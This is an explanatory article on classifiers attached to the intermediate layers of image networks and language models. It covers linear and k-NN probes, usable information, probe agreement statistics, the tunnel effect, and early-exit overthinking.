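# Classifiers on the intermediate layers of neural networks: what they reveal and when they disagree with the output

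## What does a classifier on an intermediate layer measure?

The first layer of an image classifier turns the brightness values of an image's pixels into a new list of numbers. Each later layer turns the previous layer's list into another, and the network outputs a class, such as "lion", after the last layer. A network can have a handful of layers or several hundred. An intermediate classifier is a small extra classifier that predicts the class from one of the lists in between. By adding one at each of many layers, researchers get a series of predictions for the same image. They can use the series to study how the class emerges inside the network, to find faults in training, or to save computation by stopping before the last layer.

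Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its most common form. They compared their classifiers to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. What a classifier measures depends on how it is built, what it is trained to predict and what its answers are compared with.

### Layers, features and logits

An intermediate representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input at some layer before the last. Each number is a feature. In a network for D classes, the last layer produces D numbers called logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for lion, zebra and antelope become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.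 Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit is also the most probable. That class is the network's final prediction. In a language model, the classes are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the final prediction is the model's top-ranked next token.

In the last layer, each logit is usually a weighted sum of the features from the layer below, plus a constant. The earlier layers therefore have to produce a representation from which weighted sums can pick out the class. Linear separability is how well a linear classifier can tell the classes apart in a representation. Training directly encourages it only at the last layer, and Alain and Bengio point out that any linear separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

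### The linear probe

A linear probe puts the same simple device on an earlier layer. Write h_k for the representation at layer k. The probe computes

softmax(W h_k + b)

where W is a table of weights with one row for each class and b holds one constant for each class. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct class. With the probabilities above, the loss is 0.41 if the animal is a lion and 2.41 if it is an antelope. Because the probe is linear, this minimisation is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. That is a real advantage for a measuring instrument: a bad reading reflects the representation or a shortage of data, and not an unlucky training run. Alain and Bengio held off from probes with several layers partly because those lose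 the guarantee.

The classifier's accuracy should be measured on images it was not trained on, because a linear classifier with enough features can memorise its training set. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, fitted linear classifiers to layers of VGG16, an image network, using the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. The classifier fitted after the first convolution classified every training image correctly, even though the first layer had not solved the task.

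The main practical problem is the number of features. Convolutional networks arrange their features in a grid of positions, with many channels at each position. About halfway through ResNet-50, a standard image network, the grid is 14 by 14 with 1,024 channels, which makes 200,704 features. A linear probe for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset would need about 200 million weights there, while the whole of ResNet-50 has about 26 million. Alain and Bengio instead averaged each channel over the grid, which leaves 1,024 features and about a million weights. For another network, Inception v3, they used a fixed random set of 1,000 features at each layer. They admit that this is not quite fair, since some layers had 4,000 features and one had 426,320. They also considered a learned projection to fewer dimensions, but the projection matrix can take more storage than the probe.

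All of these shortcuts affect the results. Averaging over the grid discards where in the image a feature was active, so a probe on averaged features can miss information that a full-size probe would find. The amount of information lost probably differs from layer to layer.

### Why the network has to stay frozen

Networks learn by backpropagation, which computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient) and then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the gradient of a probe's loss reached the layers below the probe, those layers would also change to make the probe's task easier, and the probe would then measure a network it had helped to shape. Alain and Bengio prevent this with a stop-gradient, an instruction that lets values pass forward but blocks the gradient from passing back. On a finished network, it is even simpler to compute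 the features once, save them to disk and train the probe on the saved copies. This was also much faster for ResNet-50, where they could run about 100 images a second through the network but could load saved features for 6,000 images a second.

Some researchers deliberately let the classifiers' gradients change the network. They accept this change because they want better classifiers for early exit, which means stopping the computation at an intermediate classifier and using its answer. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached six "internal classifiers" to each of several image networks, at points between 15% and 90% of the total computation. Each classifier pools the feature maps down to a grid of at most 4 by 4 and applies a single linear layer. They trained the classifiers on a frozen network, and also jointly with the network from scratch by adding the classifiers'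 weighted losses to the loss at the output.

Whether the network is frozen or trained jointly with the classifiers can reverse a conclusion. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 200 classes, a Wide ResNet was right on 60.3% of test images. The best internal classifier reached 54.6% on the frozen network and 62.2% after joint training. The frozen result does not support the claim that ordinary Wide ResNets have a better answer at an intermediate layer than at the output, although the joint-training result alone might suggest it.

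In *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) compared training exits on a frozen network with training the exits and network jointly, across more networks. When a small vision transformer on ImageNet was limited to a quarter of its normal computation, accuracy was 10.2% with frozen training and 36.4% with joint training. With the full budget, it was 71.6% with frozen training and 68.4% with joint training, so joint training had improved the early classifiers at the expense of the final one. In a small ResNet, joint training ended in a different region of weight space, separated by a ridge of high loss from the solution of ordinary training. Kubaty and colleagues recommend training the network alone first and then training everything together. That may well be right for building a fast classifier, but for measuring an existing network it has the same defect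 as joint training, because the second stage changes the network being measured.

The same choice applies to language models. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) describes one family of methods that fine-tunes the model, freezes it and then trains the exits, and another that trains the model and exits together. Accuracies from the two families are not directly comparable.

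### Votes among neighbours

A k-NN probe needs no training. It stores the training images' representations at the layer being probed, then gives a new image the most common label among the stored representations nearest to its own. Baldock and colleagues used the 30 nearest and found that the probes' accuracy hardly depended on that number. They placed their probes just before a ReLU, the operation that sets negative features to zero, because they found that probes just after it did worse.

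A linear probe can give a large weight to a few useful features and ignore the rest. A k-NN probe measures distances without reweighting the features, so it may miss a class that differs from similar classes in only a few features out of thousands. In the VGG16 comparison, the k-NN probe was less accurate than the linear one until the layers where the classes had fully clustered. The difference hardly matters at the very end of the network, where a k-NN probe after the softmax disagreed with the network's final prediction on fewer than one input in 10,000.

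A k-NN probe has to store representations and search them for neighbours. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents an interactive tool built on k-NN probes. The tool first compresses the representations with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and then uses an approximate search for neighbours. Both steps can occasionally change a vote.

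### True label or network output

Suppose a photograph shows a wolf and the network classifies it as a husky. We can train a probe on the true label, "wolf", or on the network's own output, "husky". If we use true labels, the probe's accuracy on new images measures how well a simple classifier can recover the correct class from layer k. If we use the network's outputs, it measures how well a simple classifier can predict those outputs from layer k, including the mistakes. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, lists the same two options for "stitching", which means training a layer to join the bottom of one frozen network to the top of another. Alain and Bengio, and most work on image networks, use true labels, while the tuned lens, a method for language models, uses the model's output.

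The difference between training a probe on the labels and training it on the network's outputs can disappear unnoticed. If a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, its predicted classes for them nearly match the labels, so a probe trained on those images learns almost the same thing from either. The two targets differ when the probe learns from the network's full list of probabilities, or from new images on which the network makes errors.

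A classifier can also be trained on one set of labels and compared with another. In Baldock and colleagues' probes, the neighbours vote with their true labels, but the researchers compare the result with the network's final prediction because they wanted to know at what depth the network's answer was settled. They considered comparing it with the true class but decided against this because images that the network gets wrong would have needed a separate rule.

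### Easier to read without more information

Probes on later layers usually do better than probes on earlier ones, and at first sight this looks impossible. Each layer computes its representation from the previous layer's and from nothing else. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With the class as X, layer 5 as Y and layer 6 as Z, the theorem forbids layer 6 from holding more information about the class than layer 5.

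Alain and Bengio explain the puzzle by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the raw computer data for the same picture. Whether a picture of the savannah contains a lion is at most one bit of information, and the pixels already contain it. The printout holds at least as much information as the photograph, but only the photograph would help a person notice the lion in time to run.

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, whereas a linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the features. For example, suppose a representation has two features, each 0 or 1, and the class is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. No weighted sum of the two features separates the classes, so a linear probe fails. If a layer then adds a third feature, the product of the first two, the class equals the first feature plus the second minus twice the third. A linear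 probe can now classify every case correctly, even though the third feature adds no information.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. Fix a family V of predictors that the observer may use. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average cross-entropy that any member of V can reach when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) the lowest that it can reach with no input at all. The usable information is the difference:

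I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only the linear softmax classifiers, H_V(Y|X) is the loss of the best possible linear probe. With ten equally common classes, a probe without input has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, so a probe loss of 0.80 at some layer means that about 1.50 units of linearly usable information are available there. Computation can increase the amount of usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption. A coded message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any prediction target, but a reader can use only the plain text. They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, which slightly overstates the point. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives a better account, in which a feature makes existing information more usable without creating any,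 so the inequality still holds.

An experiment on a network that cannot lose information supports this. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier in which one can run every layer backwards, up to the final projection onto the classes. They recovered ImageNet images from the last representation with a relative error of about 3 in a million, yet linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers still improved steadily with depth. However, the researchers averaged the features over the image grid before fitting the classifiers, which weakens the evidence because the averaged vectors are not invertible. The network also moves detail from the grid into the channels as it goes deeper, so the averaged vectors have more dimensions in later layers, which may explain some of the improvement.

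The argument has become stronger for language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that in the standard kind of transformer, the architecture behind most language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last token. "Almost surely" here means that random initialisation and ordinary training have zero probability of producing weights for which this fails. They compared some 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same state in any model at any layer. They also recovered 20-token prompts without error from the states of GPT-2 Small at a single layer. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) confirms that GPT-2 meets the theorem's conditions and addresses the remaining problem of recovering prompts efficiently.

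So when a probe fails on such a model, anything that follows from the prompt is still present in principle, though perhaps in a form that no simple classifier can use. (The theorem does not cover image networks.) A probe's accuracy therefore measures how easily one kind of classifier can extract the class, given a certain amount of training data. Whether the network's later layers use the same information is a separate and disputed question.

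### Accuracy and agreement

A probe's accuracy is the share of inputs on which it predicts the true label, and its agreement rate is the share on which it matches the network's final prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Agreement can be measured on any images because it requires no labels. People easily mistake one figure for the other, but the two can differ widely.

If the network's final prediction is right on 90 of 100 images and the probe is right on 70, both are right on at least 60 and at most 70. The minimum is 60 because the network can be wrong on at most 10 of the 70 images the probe gets right. The table shows these two extremes and, between them, the case where the errors are independent.

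| Images out of 100 | Probe fails wherever the output fails | Errors independent | Errors never coincide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 70 | 63 | 60 |
| Only the final prediction right | 20 | 27 | 30 |
| Only the probe right | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Same answer | 70 to 80 | 63 to 66 | 60 |

The last row has ranges because two wrong answers may or may not name the same wrong class. Overall, the probe and the network agree on between 60 and 80 images, and the probe is right where the output is wrong on between 0 and 10. The accuracies alone cannot narrow these ranges. The agreement rate helps, but often not enough. For example, if the two agree on 70 images, the probe may be right where the output is wrong on between 0 and 5.

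In general, let the accuracies be a and b. The share of images on which both are right is at least a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative, and agreement is lowest when it consists of nothing else. It is highest when the less accurate classifier is right only where the other one is, and when both give the same wrong class wherever both are wrong. The agreement rate therefore lies between

a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − |a − b|.

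*Similarity of Neural Network Models* gives the same limits in terms of disagreement. With only two classes, two wrong answers are always the same, so when a + b is below 1, the minimum agreement rises from zero to 1 − a − b.

These limits matter most for early layers. If the output is right on 90% of images and an early probe on 30%, they must agree on between 20% and 40% of images, whatever happens inside the network. High agreement can be just as uninformative. According to *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), two observers who are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors are both right or both wrong in 90.5% of cases.

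Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a correction for this when they compared the errors of image networks with those of people. They take the fraction of cases in which two observers are both right or both wrong and subtract the fraction expected by chance, ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the observers' accuracies. Dividing the difference by one minus the chance value gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. In the example, the chance value is 0.66, and kappa is −0.18 if the errors never coincide and 0.41 if the probe fails wherever the output fails.

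That 0.41 is the highest kappa that a 70% probe and a 90% network can reach, so the correction doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) makes the general point that kappa still depends on the two accuracies and is always 0 if exactly one of the observers is perfect. A curve of kappa against depth can therefore rise merely because the probes' accuracy approaches the network's. Kappa in this form also ignores which wrong class each observer chose, so a probe that answers "tiger" and a network that answers "dog" count as matching on a picture of a lion. Reporting the counts themselves, with "both wrong" split into same class and different class, avoids both problems but requires the true labels.

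## Does the class become easier to read with depth?

In most trained image classifiers, the class becomes easier to read with depth, and the improvement is surprisingly steady. The best-known example is ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks of layers and sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Alain and Bengio fitted a linear probe after each block and measured its error on validation images. The error fell from 99% for a probe on the input pixels, barely better than guessing, to 31% for the probe after the last block.

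| Channels in the block's output | Probe error after each successive block |
| --- | --- |
| 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

The error rises only once, from 0.76 to 0.77, where the network shrinks its grid of positions and doubles the number of channels. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the grid, so the later probes also had more features. The extra features can't explain the whole trend, because the error falls from 0.77 to 0.51 while the number of features stays at 1,024. They may explain part of the drop from 0.51 to 0.41, where the number doubles. The error of 0.99 at the input deserves less weight because, if they averaged the pixels in the same way, that probe received only the mean red, green and blue of each photograph.

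Alain and Bengio found much the same in Inception v3 after about two weeks of training, with error falling at an almost perfectly steady rate from layer to layer. Inception v3 also has a side branch with its own classifier, which helps with training and can be discarded afterwards. They checked whether this branch learned faster than the main output and found that it was slightly ahead.

The probes can also reveal a fault that doesn't show in the training loss. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 128 fully connected layers, too many to train in the ordinary way. They then added a skip connection, a direct path around the first half of the network, and training began to work. The loss fell, but the network had learned to classify digits with its second half alone. Probes on the first half found no useful signal, even though the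 weights there were not zero.

### Why the order might arise

Training encourages linear separability only at the last layer, yet almost every layer improves on the one before. Alain and Bengio call this pattern somewhat "greedy" and leave it unexplained. Part of the reason is probably that a single layer can reshape the representation only so much, so the layers before it must already make the classes nearly linearly separable.

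The design of ResNet suggests a more specific reason. Each block takes a representation x and outputs x + r(x), where r is a correction that the block computes. Ignore the activation functions between blocks and the three places where the representation changes size. The final representation is then the first one plus all the corrections, h₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ. Apart from its constant, a logit with weights w splits up in the same way:

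w·h₀ + w·r₁ + … + w·rₙ

Every block therefore adds its own term to the logit for each class. Gradient descent can improve the output by changing any of these terms, in early blocks as well as late ones, so we would expect a series of small corrections, each making the class a little easier to read. However, Inception v3 lacks the x + r(x) form and its curve is about as smooth, so the residual form can't be the only reason the curves are smooth.

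A class is not mathematically guaranteed to become easier to read at each layer. In *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the two steps of a typical layer separately. The first is an affine map, which computes weighted sums and adds constants. If this map sends different points to different places, it leaves linear separability unchanged, because every flat boundary after the map corresponds to one before it. Any gain must come from the second step, an activation function such as ReLU, which can also undo existing separation.

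Their measure is stricter than probe accuracy. Let A be the examples of one class and B all the others. Consider every flat boundary that keeps the whole of A on one side, and let m be the smallest number of B's examples that end up on that side too. The score is

s(A, B) = 1 − m/|A|

where |A| is the number of examples in A. If there are 100 lions and the best boundary that keeps all of them also lets in 20 other animals, the lions' score is 0.8. The score for zebras may be quite different. One stray lion in the middle of the zebras can ruin the lions' score while hardly changing the accuracy of a probe, so the measure picks up problems that accuracy averages away, but it is also sensitive to a single mislabelled image.

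Wei and colleagues derived conditions under which an activation must preserve the existing separation and add at least a certain amount more. Of the 18,360 small controlled cases they tested, the conditions guaranteed that no separation would be lost in 8,202, and in all of these the score rose by at least the guaranteed amount. In a vision transformer, they could certify complete separation earlier when they measured just after the activation. These results apply only to the examples measured, not to new images. They explain how a layer can make a class easier to read, but not why nearly every layer does so after ordinary training.

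### The law of data separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a regularity that is much more exact than a falling error curve. They measured how tightly each class clusters compared with how far apart the classes are:

D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺)

SS_w is a matrix that describes how far examples lie from the mean of their own class, and SS_b describes how far the class means lie from the overall mean. The plus sign denotes a pseudo-inverse, which is needed because SS_b usually has no ordinary inverse. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of the product. With a single feature, D is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. He and Su call D the "separation fuzziness", and a low value means tight, well-separated classes.

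If D₀ is the value for the raw input and D_l the value after layer l, the law is

D_l ≈ ρ^l D₀

for some ρ between 0 and 1. Each layer multiplies the fuzziness by about the same factor. In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every 3.45 layers. If the logarithm of D is plotted against depth, the law predicts a straight line. The correlations in nine such networks were between −0.997 and −1.000. He and Su found the same pattern in convolutional networks such as AlexNet and VGG, and in residual networks when they measured once per block.

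Under the law, a probe's accuracy can level off halfway through a network while D continues to shrink at the same rate. For example, if two equally common classes follow bell curves of equal width along one feature, the best threshold misclassifies 31% of examples at D = 4, 16% at D = 1, about 2.3% at D = 0.25, and about 0.003% at D = 0.0625. Each of these steps divides D by four, which would take about seven layers of the Fashion-MNIST network. The first two steps improve accuracy by about 15 and 14 percentage points, and the last by about 2.

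The law also has limits. He and Su measured D on the training data, and the pattern appears only late in training. In the 20-layer network, it began to emerge after about 100 passes through the data. Before that, the lower layers reduced D faster than the upper ones, and in an untrained network D could increase with depth. Adding layers did not always help, since on Fashion-MNIST networks with 8 layers ended with a lower D than networks with 20.

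D can shrink with depth even when the classes become no easier to separate linearly. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves, under certain assumptions about the weights, that a measure similar to D shrinks at least geometrically across the layers of a network without activation functions. Such a network is a single linear map, so a linear probe on any layer is equivalent to some linear classifier on the input, and the best possible probe can't improve with depth. The layers reduce the measure by shrinking the directions in which members of the same class differ, which makes the clusters tighter.

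### When the classes separate early

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) studied networks in which this tightening takes up many layers. They trained fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on small images and fitted linear probes throughout. Probe accuracy rose quickly in the early layers, which they call the extractor, and then stayed nearly flat through the rest, which they call the tunnel. They defined the tunnel as starting at the layer where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy.

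On CIFAR-10, the tunnel began at layer 4 of 13 in the fully connected network, layer 7 of 19 in VGG-19 and layer 20 of 34 in a ResNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it began at layer 8 in VGG-19 and layer 29 in the ResNet. Adding layers to a fully connected network lengthened only the tunnel, which still began at the fourth layer. The number of classes seems to matter more than the number of images. In VGG-19, the tunnel began at the same layer for CIFAR-10 as for CINIC-10, a much larger dataset that also has ten classes.

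The representations continued to change inside the tunnel. Examples of each class moved closer together and the class centres moved apart. The numerical rank, roughly the number of directions in which the representations vary appreciably, fell to about the number of classes.

This resembles neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho described in 2020. It occurs when training continues after a network already classifies its training images correctly. In the last layer before the output, the examples of each class contract almost to a single point. These class points become equally far from one another, and the output layer comes to assign each example to the class whose point is nearest. The low rank follows directly, because K points span at most K − 1 dimensions around their common centre. Neural collapse occurs mainly on training images. Researchers who study the effect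 told the AI research website AIhub that it also develops on test images, but much more slowly. He and Su found that their law appears earlier in training than neural collapse.

The trained network depends on the tunnel. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, performance dropped significantly. The later layers must at least pass on the separated classes in a form that the output layer can use. But the task did not require the extra layers, since a shorter VGG trained from scratch did about as well as the full one, as long as it had at least as many layers as the extractor.

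How common tunnels are depends on the networks examined. By the 95% criterion, the ResNet-50 in the table above has none, because its last probe is right 69% of the time and the one before it 61%, which is less than 95% of 69%. Sorting photographs into 1,000 classes apparently uses all 16 blocks, whereas sorting tiny pictures into ten classes does not.

*What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared 64 networks using 8,604 linear probes. It defined the tunnel by how much accuracy a probe loses on new classes from other datasets between the best layer and the last one before the output. The loss was more than a fifth of the best accuracy in 39 networks and negligible in only 4. However, most of those networks were trained on only 100 classes, and many on small images. Of eight widely used models trained on the full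 ImageNet, most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had a weak one.

Their controlled comparisons suggest why. Training on more classes greatly weakened the tunnel when the number of training images was fixed at 10,000. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the share of accuracy retained from 64% to 78%. Increasing the depth of a VGG-like network from 11 layers to 17 lowered that share from 89% to 69%.

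Harun and colleagues also disagree with Masarczyk and colleagues about whether the tunnel is specific to a task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Replacing the first task's tunnel with the second's did not hurt accuracy on the first task (92.0% before and 92.5% after). When Harun and colleagues did the same with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy on the first task fell from 74% to 54%. A network probably compresses in its later layers when the task is easy for its size, so results from CIFAR-10 may not hold for larger problems.

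### Language models

A language model's next-token predictions keep improving through the final layers. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) applied each model's own output layer to its intermediate representations, a method known as the logit lens. They measured perplexity, where a value of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. On Wikipedia text, perplexity fell from more than 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end.

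He and Su (2024) propose in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* that this improvement also follows a geometric law. For each layer, they fit a linear regression that predicts the next token's number in the vocabulary from the layer's representation, and measure the fraction of the variance left unexplained. In models of the GPT, Llama, Mistral and Mamba families, among others, each layer multiplied this fraction by about the same factor. The law failed for T5, which has a separate encoder and decoder, and was noisy for BERT, which learns to fill in masked words.

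This is weaker evidence than the law for images. A token's number is a poor target for regression, since tokens 500 and 501 may be unrelated. The effect can also be very small, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale less convincing. For GPT-1 the factor was 0.993, so the unexplained fraction fell by only about 7% over its 12 layers.

When a probe predicts something other than the next token, such as the sentiment or topic of a text, the last layer is often not the best one to use. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the representations at every layer of several language models on 32 standard tasks. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. Only 10 of the 32 were ordinary classification tasks. Many of the others, such as clustering and ranking texts by similarity,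 depend on distances between representations, so they resemble a k-NN probe more than a linear one. The comparison also somewhat favors the intermediate layers, because it sets the best of many against a single last layer. Still, average performance also peaks in the intermediate layers.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found both patterns on the same multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy with the logit lens was flat for roughly the first half of the network and then rose sharply, while accuracy with trained linear probes peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth and then declined. The best layer therefore depends on what one tries to read from it.

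It is less clear why the middle layers do best. Skean and colleagues attribute it to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each next piece of a sequence. As evidence, they show that probe accuracy on ImageNet rose through to the last layer in four vision transformers trained in other ways, but peaked in the middle of AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image. That is a good comparison, but BERT is not autoregressive and its intermediate layers also beat its last one. A simpler explanation is that the last layers specialise in the training task and discard information the task does not need. This does not fit perfectly either, because BEiT, one of the four vision transformers, learns to fill in masked patches and still improves through to the last layer.

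Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues instead link better probes to compression. In the middle layers of many models, the first token's representation grows to as much as 1,000 or 10,000 times its earlier size. They proved that a token this large makes the representations of a prompt's tokens, taken together, vary mostly along a single direction. When they removed the update that produces the giant token in Llama 3 8B, the compression disappeared. This shows that the giant token causes the compression, but the link to better probes rests on the two occurring at similar depths. This compression also differs from the tunnel's, in which the examples of a whole class draw together, because one huge token can dominate the measurement whatever the other tokens do.

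Later studies of other kinds of data also favour the middle layers but do not settle why. *Superior Molecular Representations from Intermediate Encoder Layers* (2025) argues for using intermediate layers in models of molecules, whose users almost always take the last layer. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) recommends layer 10 of Evo, a model of DNA, for predicting antibiotic resistance in new species. Layer 10 comes just before the compression sets in fully at layer 11, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place the peak within the compressed layers.

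### What the average hides

All these curves are averages over many inputs, so they can rise gradually even if each image switches from wrong to right at a single layer, as long as different images switch at different layers. The averages can also hide images that switch from right to wrong. The rise from 61% to 69% at the last block of ResNet-50 could mean that the block corrects 8 images in every 100 and makes none wrong, or that it corrects 39 and makes 31 wrong.

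In language models, the depth at which the correct prediction appears varies between tokens. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) presents a method that computes the error for each token at each layer, which separates tokens that the model predicts correctly early on from those that need its full depth. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) gives examples from GPT-2. For some words, the correct prediction appears in an early layer and never changes. Generally, though, it forms around the middle layers, and later layers only make it more probable.

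## How often do early classifiers agree with the final output, and which is right when they differ?

To find out whether later layers correct or spoil earlier predictions, we have to follow each image separately. Kaya and colleagues did this with their six internal classifiers on four image networks (VGG-16, ResNet-56, a Wide ResNet and MobileNet) and three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet). The results below come from frozen networks unless joint training is mentioned.

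Kaya and colleagues say that a network overthinks an image if any internal classifier gives the correct class. Overthinking is wasteful if the final prediction is also correct, because the remaining layers only add computation. It is destructive if the final prediction is wrong. This definition only requires an early classifier to be right. It doesn't require the later layers to have caused the error, and the evidence that they did is much weaker than the term "overthinking" implies.

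### One network, image by image

The most detailed results are for VGG-16 on the 10,000 test images of Tiny ImageNet. The table groups the images by the first classifier to classify them correctly. The third column follows from the other two by subtraction, and all figures are rounded.

| First classifier to be right | Images out of 100 | Final prediction right | Final prediction wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
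| 1st (15% of computation) | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| 2nd (30%) | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| 3rd (45%) | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 4th (60%) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5th (75%) | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 6th (90%) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Final output | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| None | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 59 | 41 |

The final prediction is right on 59% of images, but at least one of the seven predictions is right on 75%. So an earlier classifier had the correct class for 16 of every 41 images that the final prediction gets wrong.

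The first classifier is less accurate than the output on these 100 images. It is right on 24, and the output is right on 59. Both are right on 21, so when exactly one is right, it is the output in 38 cases and the first classifier in 3. Both are wrong on the other 38 images, where they may give the same wrong answer or different ones, so their overall agreement rate is between 21% and 59%.

The sixth classifier is much closer to the output in accuracy, being right on 59.3% of images compared with the output's 58.6%. No earlier classifier gets the last 4 images in the "final output" row right, so the output is right and the sixth classifier wrong on at least 4 images in 100, and the reverse must be true on nearly 5. When only one of the two is right, it is about equally likely to be either.

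In both cases, the more accurate classifier is right more often when only one of the two is right. This always holds, because the gap between two classifiers' accuracies equals the share of images that only the better one gets right minus the share that only the worse one gets right. In the other three networks, the best internal classifier on Tiny ImageNet was 1.0 to 5.7 points less accurate than the output. Following a less accurate early classifier over the output helps only if we can recognise the images that it gets right and the output gets wrong.

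### How much of the computation is unnecessary?

Kaya and colleagues found that, across their networks, an early classifier was already correct for 95% of images on CIFAR-10, 81% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on Tiny ImageNet. Stopping at the first correct prediction, and running to the end only when no early prediction was correct, would save 73%, 55% and 40% of the computation, respectively. For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, average computation would fall by 43%.

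These shares are a lenient measure, because an image counts as soon as one classifier gets it right, even if the next one gets it wrong. Lucky guesses also count, and they are more common when there are few classes. Six independent random guesses would include the correct class 47% of the time with ten classes, but only 3% of the time with 200. The internal classifiers are far better than random, so luck can't account for most of the 95%. But the difference between CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet probably reflects the number of classes as well as how hard the images are.

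### Do the later layers destroy correct answers?

Accuracy rose by 4 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on CIFAR-100 and 14 on Tiny ImageNet when an input counted as correct if any classifier, early or final, got it right. Kaya and colleagues use this gain to measure the destructive effect, in which an early classifier is right but the final output is wrong. The effect accounts for up to half of a network's errors. They also induced it with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network output the attacker's chosen class.

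Their explanation is that early classifiers recognise the most prominent object, while later layers pick up finer details that are irrelevant. They found 46 images that only the first classifier got right and, for some of these, made heat maps of the regions that influenced the predictions. In a picture of a banana, the first classifier relied on the overall shape, while the output relied on details such as the exposed tip and predicted ice cream. The explanation is plausible for these pictures, but they are a small, selected set. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and defines overthinking as the corruption of a correct early prediction by noise in deeper layers.

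The counts alone can't establish this, because extra predictions raise the total even if their errors are random. Suppose each of the six classifiers had an independent 8% chance of being right on an image that the output gets wrong. At least one would then be right on

1 − 0.92⁶ ≈ 39%

of the output's errors, which is the 16 out of 41 in the VGG-16 table. Classifiers that fail on 92% of the output's errors would be enough to produce the whole effect.

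Early classifiers can be usefully compared with a group of separately trained networks, where no network comes before or after another. Research on multiple choice learning, which trains several networks so that at least one of them is likely to be right, provides figures for such groups. In *Auxiliary Class Based Multiple Choice Learning*, Kim, Jung and Park (2021) independently trained five ordinary VGG-16s as a baseline. They reported how often all five were wrong and how often the average of their probabilities gave the wrong class. The difference between these error rates is the accuracy gained by counting an answer as correct when any of the five networks is right, instead of using their average.

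| Dataset | Gain within one network (Kaya and colleagues) | Gain across five separate VGG-16s (Kim and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 points | 5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 points | 13 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 14 points | 13 points |

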